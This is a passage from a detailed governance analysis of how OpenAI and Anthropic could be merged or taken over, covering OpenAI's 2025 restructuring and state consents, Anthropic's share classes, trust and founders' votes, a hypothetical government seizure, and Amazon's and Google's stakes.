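Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. On December 27, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would hold shares but lose control. Investors were pushing for a change, and Fried and Reiter write that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its commercial company, which capped investors' profits, with one that had no cap.

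In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control on May 5, after discussions with both attorneys general's offices. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions". In September, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that it had a non-binding agreement with Microsoft.

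OpenAI gave California formal notice on October 10 and 13, and the two sides reached their agreement on October 27. The next day, Delaware announced that it would not object, and Microsoft and OpenAI signed their new contract.

Delaware's consent took the longest of those with known dates, at 384 days from the start of the review. Microsoft's binding consent also came on the last day, so its negotiations may have delayed the closing too. California's formal notice period lasted only about two weeks because OpenAI had already been negotiating with the state for months.

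The states used the time to change the deal. The nonprofit kept control, and its stake rose from a reported $30 billion in January 2025 to $130 billion when the deal closed. Part of that increase came from OpenAI's higher valuation, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) estimates that the nonprofit's share of the company also rose, to 26% from between 9% and 19%.

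Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sought much bigger changes in court. In 2026 he lost because the statute of limitations barred his lawsuit, and his lawyer said he would appeal, according to Eadicicco and Duffy. That ruling doesn't settle whether OpenAI was faithful to its charitable purpose. If an appeal revived the case, it could disrupt the company's leadership or structure during a merger, so a careful partner would want the contract to protect against that.

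### Investors and the delayed listing

OpenAI's structure page says that all equity holders now own the same type of traditional stock, but its certificate of incorporation suggests a more complicated arrangement. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, divided into several series. Companies don't always issue all the shares they authorise, but Microsoft's annual report also suggests that its stake may be in convertible securities.

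Preferred shares would matter if they gave SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia or the venture firm Thrive Capital a class vote on a merger, like the one Larch's investors had. Fried and Reiter describe only the Foundation's veto when they discuss vetoes over OpenAI's transactions. That is some evidence that the certificate contains no class veto, although investors could have one in a private agreement.

Investors can also get what they want from OpenAI by withholding money. SoftBank's condition helped to end the profit cap, which had limited investors' returns since 2019. OpenAI needs money again and has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more in September, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter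 was about $13.5 billion. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had secured $11 billion.

The whole round would give the new investors only about 1.6% of the company, so they would have few votes on a merger. But reluctant investors can bargain for vetoes as well as a lower price, and a future partner would need the consent of each investor who held a veto.

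The weak demand would also make it harder to agree on terms with Anthropic, which listed in November and was worth about $1.4 trillion at the start of December. If the two companies merged by exchanging shares at these valuations, OpenAI's shareholders would own about 47% of the combined company, and the Foundation about 12%. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Stephan, 2026) reports that one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations should not be within 20% of each other. On that view, OpenAI is worth at most $1.12 trillion and its shareholders should get no more than 44%.

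OpenAI filed a prospectus confidentially in June 2026 and has not made it public. Greg Brockman, its president, said on November 4 that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. Exame reports that the company is now aiming for the first half of that year. US rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts formally presenting to investors, so the prospectus could appear by spring 2027.

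The prospectus should show which investor rights end when OpenAI lists. It should also show whether the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contract will survive, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm.

The government could take a stake in OpenAI before the listing. OpenAI was discussing this with the Trump administration in June, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether the shares would be new or come from existing holders such as the Foundation. If the Foundation gave up 5% of the company, its stake would fall to about 21%, but it would still appoint every director.

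### The promise to assist another project

The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles from 2018, separate from the certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. In the original text, OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

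The promise still stands, at least formally. Not For Private Gain found it on OpenAI's website in September 2026. Delaware's conditions require OpenAI Group to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, and California's conditions require the company to publish those principles. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was one of the key concessions.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter would be hard for anyone to enforce. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement explains that the promise is not legally binding on the company because it is not in the certificate. A rival lab would have no contract to sue on. An attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty by letting OpenAI compete with a safer project that was close to success, but OpenAI could dispute whether the other project was safe, shared its values or was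 close to AGI. OpenAI might also rewrite the Charter first. The memorandum requires that California get notice of a change to the mission in the certificate, but it does not mention changes to the Charter.

The clause would be more useful to a board that already wanted to consolidate. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI's true mission is for AGI to go well for humanity, not to be the one that builds it. Directors who agreed could use the Charter to explain why they were giving up a commercial lead, and the certificate's rule on safety decisions to explain why they had ignored the cost to shareholders.

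The board would first have to accept that another lab was ahead. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain. A board that believes him is unlikely to conclude that another lab will reach AGI first. The Foundation's warrant also gives it a reason to keep OpenAI competing, because the company's share price would probably never rise tenfold if it stopped.

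Even if the board invoked the clause, OpenAI could assist another project without merging with it. It could stop its own training runs, license its models to the other project and lend it chips. The Foundation's rights to approve mergers would probably not apply, though the safety committee might have to agree to the transfer of weights.

### An agreed merger, step by step

Suppose Larch has grown large enough to take over OpenAI Group, and the two managements agree on terms in early January 2027. The consents on OpenAI's side would come in roughly this order.

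1. Larch asks Microsoft for a waiver that keeps Larch's technology out of Microsoft's licence. The companies also check OpenAI's cloud contracts and investor agreements for other consents. These talks have no legal deadline.
2. The Foundation's safety committee reviews who will hold the model weights and who will be able to stop a release after the merger.
3. OpenAI Group's board approves the agreement and declares it advisable.
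4. The Foundation notifies both attorneys general. If the notice is complete on January 11, the Foundation can consent on February 1 at the earliest.
5. The Foundation's board approves the merger in writing, and the companies sign.
6. OpenAI Group's stockholders get at least 20 days' notice and then vote. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% in favour, the merger needs a little over 24% more, plus a majority in any class that votes separately.
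7. The federal antitrust agencies review the merger. The usual waiting period is 30 days and can overlap with the stockholders' notice, but the agencies can extend it by asking for more documents.
8. The companies file the merger with Delaware's Secretary of State.

If nobody objected or asked for more information, the merger could close in early March, about seven weeks after the notice to the states. The fourth and fifth steps come in an unusual order. Companies often sign a merger agreement before seeking official clearance, but OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval before it can sign, and the Foundation must notify the states 21 days before it approves. Both attorneys general would therefore see the deal while the companies could still easily change it.

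The state attorneys general would probably ask for changes to Larch's takeover of OpenAI. The takeover would end the Foundation's control of OpenAI unless the Foundation received similar rights in the combined company, and keeping that control was one of the states' main demands in 2025. OpenAI abandoned its first restructuring plan after talking to the attorneys general, without a court order, so they might not need to sue this time either.

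The companies could avoid much of this by making OpenAI the buyer. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares, control of OpenAI Group would not change, and the 21-day notice would probably not apply. Larch's owners would have to accept a board that the Foundation appoints. Two-thirds of the shareholders outside the Foundation could remove only a third of the directors in any year.

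## Who controls Anthropic: the trust, the founders' share and public shareholders

The OpenAI Foundation can by itself stop a takeover of OpenAI, but at Anthropic two bodies share that power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, a company of Anthropic's seven co-founders, has a majority of the votes on general stockholder matters. A merger partner would have to persuade directors whom the trust can replace, and then most of the founders.

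Anthropic's Class A shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Financer's summary of the final prospectus gives a price of $83 a share, above Anthropic's announced range of $70 to $78. Anthropic sold 956.35 million new shares, and the founders sold 23.65 million of their own. The charter and the trust agreement are now public exhibits, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) cites both.

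### Five classes of shares

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of common stock listed in the registration statement. Three carry votes but no claim on the company's value.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and funds | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Certain special matters | No |
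| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of most directors | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares keep large investors from voting, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares let its Foundation choose the board. An Anthropic Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder transfers it to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who bought Amazon's shares could vote them even though Amazon can't. Delaware law still gives nonvoting shares a class vote on charter amendments that would worsen their special rights. The partners can therefore veto those amendments, but not mergers in general.

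According to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that employee has pledged to charity, and the class expires when the founders' Class F share does. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) cites a report in The Information that employees would break ties on some corporate issues. If those issues include mergers, a partner would also need employees' approval.

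### Seven board seats

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. But the trust's majority is less secure than it appears, because one of its four seats has additional approval requirements, according to Sharma. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, says in DT Next's *Corporate experiment* that a board committee controlled by the founders can help overrule that appointment.

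If the committee can block the appointment outright, the trust can be sure of filling only three seats, the same number as the founders. The last seat would need the agreement of both sides. If they failed to agree and left it empty, the board could split three to three on a merger, and the merger would fail.

The trust can't order its directors to vote a certain way. It also doesn't direct the company's daily activities or set its strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, but it could keep replacing directors until the board was willing to dismiss him.

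The trust has a more direct say in one kind of safety decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, requires both the trust and the board to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems pose unavoidable risks. This power comes from a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter.

### Why new shares do not dilute the founders

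Supervoting shares at most companies carry a fixed number of votes each, often ten. The founders' percentage then falls whenever the company issues enough ordinary shares to other people. Anthropic's Class F share works differently because its number of votes changes. On the record date for each vote, the company counts the Class A votes and gives the Class F share enough votes to make up 50.1% of the total:

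Class F votes = Class A votes × 50.1 ÷ 49.9

Each founder held about 240 million Class A shares before the offering, or 3.6% to 3.7% of the class, according to Financial Express. That implies a total of roughly 6.65 billion Class A shares at the time, and the offering added about 0.96 billion more.

| | Class A votes | Class F votes | Class F's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offering | 6.65 billion | 6.68 billion | 50.1% |
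| After the offering | 7.61 billion | 7.64 billion | 50.1% |
| If Anthropic then doubled Class A to buy a rival | 15.22 billion | 15.28 billion | 50.1% |

If the Class F share had carried a fixed 6.68 billion votes, the offering alone would have cut its voting power to about 47%. Under the actual rule, Anthropic could buy an entire rival lab with Class A shares and Founder LLC would keep its voting majority. The rival's former owners might own half of the combined company's value, but they would share 49.9% of the votes with the other Class A shareholders.

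The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which Financial Express puts at 1.6% of the total vote per founder after the offering, or about 11% for all seven. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61% of the vote in total. Their economic stake is far smaller. The Next Web reported before the offering that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company.

### How the founders vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority normally decides, so any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the stockholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need a higher threshold, and if a merger is one of them, four founders would not be enough.

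Founders who lose the internal vote can still vote their own Class A shares against the deal. Three dissenters would have about 4.8% of the total vote, too little to outweigh the Class F share. Their opposition could still hurt a merger, because the founders include the company's chief science officer and chief compute officer, who would be hard to replace in a combined research programme.

If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F share generally splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes cast, provided there is a quorum. Suppose that three founders favour a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. Holders of 80% of Class A vote, and 60% of those votes favour the deal. The Class F share then casts 60% of its votes in favour as well:

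- Class A: 49.9% × 80% × 60% = about 24.0% of all votes
- Class F: 50.1% × 60% = about 30.1% of all votes

The merger passes with about 54% of the total. Without the Class F share it would have failed, because only 48% of all Class A shares supported it and Delaware law counts outstanding votes, not votes cast. If the founders deadlock and turnout is 80%, a merger needs about 55.5% of the Class A votes cast. Public shareholders would then have real influence, although the founders themselves hold about 22% of Class A.

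### What happens when the founders leave

If Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, the company begins a 450-day transition, after which it takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Business Standard reports that founders have to keep a minimum number of shares to be eligible. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the founders' special vote.

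If five of the seven founders left on February 1, 2027, the 90 days would end on May 2, 2027, and the transition would end on July 25, 2028. The two remaining founders would presumably direct the Class F share until then, so a partner counting on the founders' departure would have to wait almost 18 months.

After the Class F share ends, Class A holders decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also divides into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, which makes it harder for a bidder to replace the board quickly. If the trust still has its Class T share, it continues to elect a majority of the board.

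### The trust and its critics

Anthropic created the trust in 2023. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who drafted the trust explain that the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful. They also explain that the trust would, over time, gain the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five "financially disinterested" members. Anthropic's executives picked the first five.

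When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In May 2024, when the article appeared, the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors and was due to elect two from July and three from November.

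Critics doubted that these seats would matter in a conflict with investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A follow-up post, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, was less pessimistic. It interpreted the charter to mean that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers before then.

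The same charter required Anthropic to give the trust five calendar days to intervene before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half of the voting power. The trust would have very little time to study a merger, but it might have enough to replace a few directors.

By late 2025, the charter offered two ways to override the trust. One required approval from 85% of the company's voting stock. The other required approval from 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred shares, and 75% of the other voting preferred shares. Stockholders could therefore override the trust, as critics had said, but investors needed the founders' support unless they gathered 85% of all the votes.

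The new structure for the listing changed who can overrule the trust. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can do so together. Public investors cannot do so on their own, nor can the founders with the Class F share alone. Stokel-Walker also finds that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties. The charter gives the exact percentages, which a merger partner's lawyers would need to check along with the list of matters on which Class E votes.

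This only partly answers the 2024 complaint. The trust agreement is public, and a group of investors can no longer abolish the trust for getting in the way of profits. But the founders, who are the most likely to disagree with the trust about a merger, now need only the employees' support to overrule it. Fried says the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was a gamble on their character, and that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees raised questions about their independence.

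Ordinary investors also have little chance of enforcing the trust agreement. Sharma explains that an outside shareholder or group must hold at least 10% of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" for a year and keep that stake throughout any lawsuit. These exclude the Class F share and any shares that trustees own. Ten percent of Class A is about 760 million shares, worth around $63 billion at the offering price. Someone who first bought shares on listing day could not qualify before November 2027.

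The company, the voting trustees and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting that threshold. But all three might support a friendly merger. If the trustees broke their own rules to allow it, there might be nobody with both the right and the motive to sue over the breach. Stockholders could still bring other claims, such as a suit against the directors.

### A friendly merger

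Suppose Larch, the invented lab, has grown large enough to buy Anthropic, and both managements want the deal. Anthropic's board has to approve the agreement first. If all seven directors attend, approval normally takes four votes, so the three directors whom the founders elect need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors. If the trust disliked the deal, it could replace its directors before they voted.

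If the founders agreed to a merger, the stockholders' vote would be close to a formality. The amended prospectus gives the founders a majority on matters on which stockholders vote "generally". That normally includes a merger, because Delaware law puts it to all the voting stock together. Delaware requires a majority of the outstanding votes, which the Class F share has by itself. The merger would therefore pass even if every other Class A holder voted no, unless the charter adds a separate class vote. Anthropic also told investors that the structure could make an unwanted merger more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

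The listing probably ended any class vetoes that preferred investors held, but Anthropic now has to follow the federal rules for votes at listed companies. It would normally have to file a preliminary proxy statement, the document that explains a proposed vote, at least 10 days before sending stockholders the final one. Delaware then requires 20 days' notice. If the companies signed and filed on January 11, 2027, the vote could take place on about February 10. It would be later if the Securities and Exchange Commission had comments or if Larch paid in new shares, which it would have to register first. Anthropic has no charitable parent, so the 21-day notice that the OpenAI Foundation owes to two states would not apply.

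The trust's position after a merger depends on which company survives. If Larch absorbed Anthropic, the Class T share would disappear or be converted into something else. Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter amendment that harms it, but Delaware courts have held that a merger with the same effect does not trigger that vote unless the charter says so. The Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. If these also cover changes made through a merger, Larch would need either the trust's consent or enough votes to override it. Otherwise, the trust would be protected mostly by its seats on the board.

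Making Anthropic the buyer would be simpler. The trust and Founder LLC would keep their shares, and Larch's owners would receive Class A stock. Anthropic could buy Larch through a subsidiary, in which case Delaware law usually wouldn't require a vote by Anthropic's stockholders. Nasdaq rules generally require a vote if a company issues new stock equal to 20% or more of its existing stock, but the Class F share's votes could be enough to pass that too.

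A merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would be much harder to arrange, because Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, which each protect their own company's mission, could not both choose a majority of the same board. One of them could keep a board at a subsidiary, but the parent company would own the subsidiary's assets, and Unilever used that position to get around Ben & Jerry's independent board. The two bodies could instead agree to appoint directors jointly, but this would require changing at least one charter and probably getting the agreement of the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

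### A hostile bid

Suppose Anthropic's board rejects Larch. Without a merger agreement, Larch cannot put a merger to the stockholders, so it offers to buy Class A shares directly from their owners. At $83 each, all the Class A shares that the founders do not own would cost roughly $490 billion. Larch would then have about 39% of the general vote but could not elect any directors, because the Class F share decides three seats and the Class T share decides the other four.

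Buying Amazon's and Google's shares would increase Larch's share of Anthropic's value but still leave Larch with less than half of the general vote. These Class N shares would generally become Class A shares when Larch bought them, but the Class F share would gain votes at the same time.

Larch would do better to approach the founders. With the support of four of them, it could win the three seats that stockholders elect, unless Founder LLC's rules set a higher threshold. It would still need a fourth director, and the trust could refuse to appoint one who favoured the deal. If Larch waited for the founders to leave, a majority of Class A could fill the same three seats over several annual meetings, but the trust would keep its majority on the board. A hostile bid therefore cannot succeed unless the trust yields or loses its powers.

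The founders' protection from investors also limits other shareholders' power to check them. Glenn Davis, who heads the Council of Institutional Investors, a group that represents pension funds, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves." If four founders decided that a merger with a weaker lab was good for humanity, and the board agreed, the other shareholders could sell their shares but could not vote down the deal.

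### Seizing two shares

The same concentration of votes might make Anthropic easier for the US government to take over. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for the property it takes, but does not require it to take a whole company. The government could therefore take just the Class T and Class F shares. These have no claim on Anthropic's value, so Porcaro thinks the compensation might be far below $1.4 trillion. He expects lawsuits, says engineers could leave, and thinks a court might be sceptical of the novel approach.

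Porcaro is largely right about control, leaving aside the price and the legal authority for a seizure. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, the trust and Founder LLC can together elect all the directors. Whoever held both shares could replace the board, perhaps after a dispute over the one trust seat that needs extra approval. The new directors could dismiss the chief executive, cancel a model's release or redirect the research. They could also license the model weights to a joint project and lend it computing power, as far as Anthropic's contracts allowed. None of these steps ordinarily needs a stockholder vote.

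The government could also use the shares to approve a merger. Its directors would sign the agreement, and the Class F share would provide a majority in the general vote. Rewriting the charter would be harder where employees or another class had a separate vote.

The plan could fail because the Class F share might lose its votes if the government acquired it. The share's power depends on founders who remain eligible members of Founder LLC, and the government would not be one of them. Many companies' supervoting shares lose their extra votes when they change hands, and a similar rule here would defeat the plan immediately. If the 90-day and 450-day periods applied instead, the government would have about 18 months of control, which might be long enough to complete a merger. The government could also try to take over Founder LLC, but the same rules on which founders count would apply.

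The Class T share looks more durable. According to KSL, Anthropic planned for the share being acquired by someone not committed to its mission. The new holder could apparently still choose directors, though they would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. If the government took only this share, it could fill at least three board seats and perhaps four. That would probably let it block a merger, but it could not be sure of completing one without the founders.

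New directors would also owe their duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, not to the government that appointed them. If a federal official on the board voted to license Anthropic's models cheaply to a federal project, stockholders could claim that the official had a personal interest in the decision and so was not protected by the safe harbour for directors of public benefit corporations. They would have a stronger case than the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing*, who challenged a committee's search for a better price.

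The two shares would not secure anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, and they could resign whatever the board decided. To bring in OpenAI, the government would still have to get the OpenAI Foundation's approval or separately seize its controlling shares, and Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models.

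## Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic, and what regulators found in such deals

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their Class N shares give them no say in choosing its directors. Any power they have over a merger must therefore come from the computing capacity they rent to Anthropic, the money they have promised it, the customers they bring, or the rights Delaware law gives every stockholder.

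### What they own

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported from the amended prospectus that Amazon would own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%. Both ended up with slightly less because Anthropic sold more shares at its listing than it had planned. Financer reports from the final prospectus that Amazon has 14.6% of 13.22 billion shares. On the same share count, Google has about 13.4%.

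| | Shares | Part of Anthropic | Part of Class N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.93 billion | 14.6% | 34% |
| Google | 1.78 billion | 13.4% | 32% |
| Amazon, if it converted all its notes | 3.48 billion | about 23.5% | about 48% |

Amazon built its stake in Anthropic largely by lending. Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) states that it invested $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans the holder can exchange for shares at a price set in advance. That price is about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). At the lower price, a $1 billion note converts into about 478 million shares, worth almost $40 billion at the $83 offering price.

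Amazon has converted only some of its notes, because it has an ownership cap of 12% and "has elected not to waive" it. That wording suggests Amazon could lift the cap, but Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon has promised to keep it. Amazon already owns more than 12% of the outstanding shares, so the cap must use some other measure. It may also count options and other shares that Anthropic has promised, which bring the total to about 18.14 billion shares. Amazon's holding is just under 11% of that total.

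Google's cap is 14.99%. If the cap applies to outstanding shares, Google could add roughly 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

Amazon's unconverted notes would make Anthropic more expensive to buy, because a buyer would normally have to pay for them too. They represent about 1.55 billion shares, worth almost $130 billion at the offering price. Convertible notes also usually have special terms for a sale of the company, such as early repayment or a right to convert first. A buyer's lawyers would need to check those terms and whether Amazon's cap would still apply.

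### The private sale and the limits on reselling

Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold 313.25 million Class N shares for $26 billion to seven companies that make chips or rent out computing power. Google and Nvidia paid about $10 billion each. The other buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. The sale could happen only if the public offering went ahead, but the offering did not depend on the sale.

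Google's purchase partly replaced money it had already promised. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion to be paid immediately and the rest if certain milestones were met (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google's purchase cut the financing Anthropic could still request from $20 billion to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic's computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it, paid about $1 billion.

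If Amazon sold all its shares to one unaffiliated buyer, the shares would gain votes and the buyer would own about 20% of Class A. The buyer would have only about 10% of the general vote because of the founders' Class F share. If it also bought Google's shares, it would have about 16% of the general vote.

Most of these sales will have to wait because existing stockholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the prospectus, or up to 365 days for the founders and certain large holders, with some earlier releases. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* says Amazon has to hold its shares for six months to a year. The last restrictions end by November 18, 2027. The shares from the private sale have no such lock-up, though US securities law still limits their resale. Lock-up agreements often make an exception for a merger or a takeover bid open to all holders, so they would probably delay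 a quiet sale of Amazon's stake more than they would delay a merger.

### Could Amazon or Google block a merger?

Neither company could block a merger by voting, unless Anthropic's charter gives Class N a separate vote on mergers. The published accounts of the charter do not mention one.

A class vote could still matter if the companies had to amend Anthropic's charter before merging. For example, Larch, the invented lab, might want to remove the right of Class N shares to gain votes on a sale. Delaware law would require a majority of Class N to approve that change. Amazon and Google together hold about 66% of the class, so they could block it jointly. Either one alone would need holders of another 16% or so to oppose the change or not vote. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would hold about 48% of Class N, just short of a veto. Larch could often avoid the vote by making the change through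 the merger itself.

Appraisal could give Amazon and Google more bargaining power than their votes. It lets shareholders refuse what a merger offers for their shares and ask a court to award them cash instead. Delaware makes an exception for big listed companies, but applies it separately to each class of shares. Class A trades on Nasdaq, so its holders would usually have no appraisal rights if they received Larch shares. Class N does not trade there and probably has far fewer than 2,000 holders of record, so Amazon and Google might have appraisal rights for their holdings, which are worth more than $300 billion at the offering price.

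Even a buyer willing to exchange shares might not have that much cash, and merger agreements often let a buyer withdraw if too many holders demand appraisal. But investors can waive appraisal rights by contract, and large investors in private companies often do. For a company that wants to buy Anthropic, one of the most important questions is whether Amazon and Google have waived theirs. If Anthropic were the buyer and merged through a subsidiary, its own stockholders would generally have no appraisal rights.

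Both companies also have influence as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $230 billion on their cloud services, and it would have trouble training or running its models if either refused to cooperate. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to their cloud customers for a commission. Clubic reports that these sales accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or almost $15 billion. A supplier that disliked Larch could make a merger more costly by renewing these agreements on worse terms, though it would also lose business.

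Their influence as lenders is weaker. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to provide up to $20 billion, which Anthropic can draw on only after Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity. Now that Anthropic is listed, Amazon would get common stock in return. The arrangement expires in May 2029, 30 months after the listing. Amazon also had an option to invest $5 billion in later funding rounds, and any amount it invested that way would be deducted from the $20 billion. It appears to have used this option, because Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports a total investment of $10 billion in the second quarter, twice what Amazon had disclosed in April.

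That would leave $15 billion from Amazon and $10 billion from Google. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Anthropic could therefore lose both credit lines and still pay a merger's early costs.

Less is known about rights to information and consultation. Court documents that The New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google had no voting rights, board seats or board observers at Anthropic. Investors in private companies often have a right to regular financial information, but that right usually ends when the company goes public. Commercial contracts can also require a lab to notify or consult a supplier before a major deal, and those duties would not end just because Anthropic went public.

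Amazon does not consolidate Anthropic's results in its accounts, which supports the view that it does not control Anthropic. Unlike Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon also did not use the equity method in April. This is weaker evidence, because the method generally applies to common stock, and Amazon then owned preferred stock and notes.

### What regulators found in the contracts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has seen much more of these agreements than the public has. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, the staff report published in January 2025, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

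FTC staff could compare contracts and internal documents that the companies would not have published. But the law restricts what the agency can reveal about trade secrets, so its report often describes a type of term without naming the contract that contains it. The report is therefore good evidence that such rights existed, but it helps little in judging whether Amazon, for example, could delay a merger.

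The staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the AI developers' revenue. The agreements also gave the cloud companies varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity rights. If a lab has to tell its supplier about a planned deal early, the supplier has time to object, make a rival offer or ask for better terms, even though a duty to consult does not give it a veto.

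The developers had also agreed to spend a large part of the investments on the investor's cloud. If Amazon invested $4 billion in a lab that had to spend $3 billion of it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would get shares and a customer for a net $1 billion, plus the cost of providing the service. A smaller cloud company could not easily compete for that customer on price alone.

FTC staff were concerned that the partnerships could affect competition by making it harder for other developers to get chips and skilled engineers, making it costly for a lab to change cloud suppliers, and giving the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The staff did not conclude that any partnership was illegal. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report.

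The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered the narrower question of whether each partnership counted as a merger it could investigate. UK law can treat an investment as a merger if it gives the investor at least "material influence" over the other company's commercial policy. Material influence is well short of control, and an investor can have it without owning a majority. If the influence later grows into control, that can count as a new merger.

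| Partnership | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: could not investigate | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: could not investigate | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: could not investigate | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 but had not gained control |

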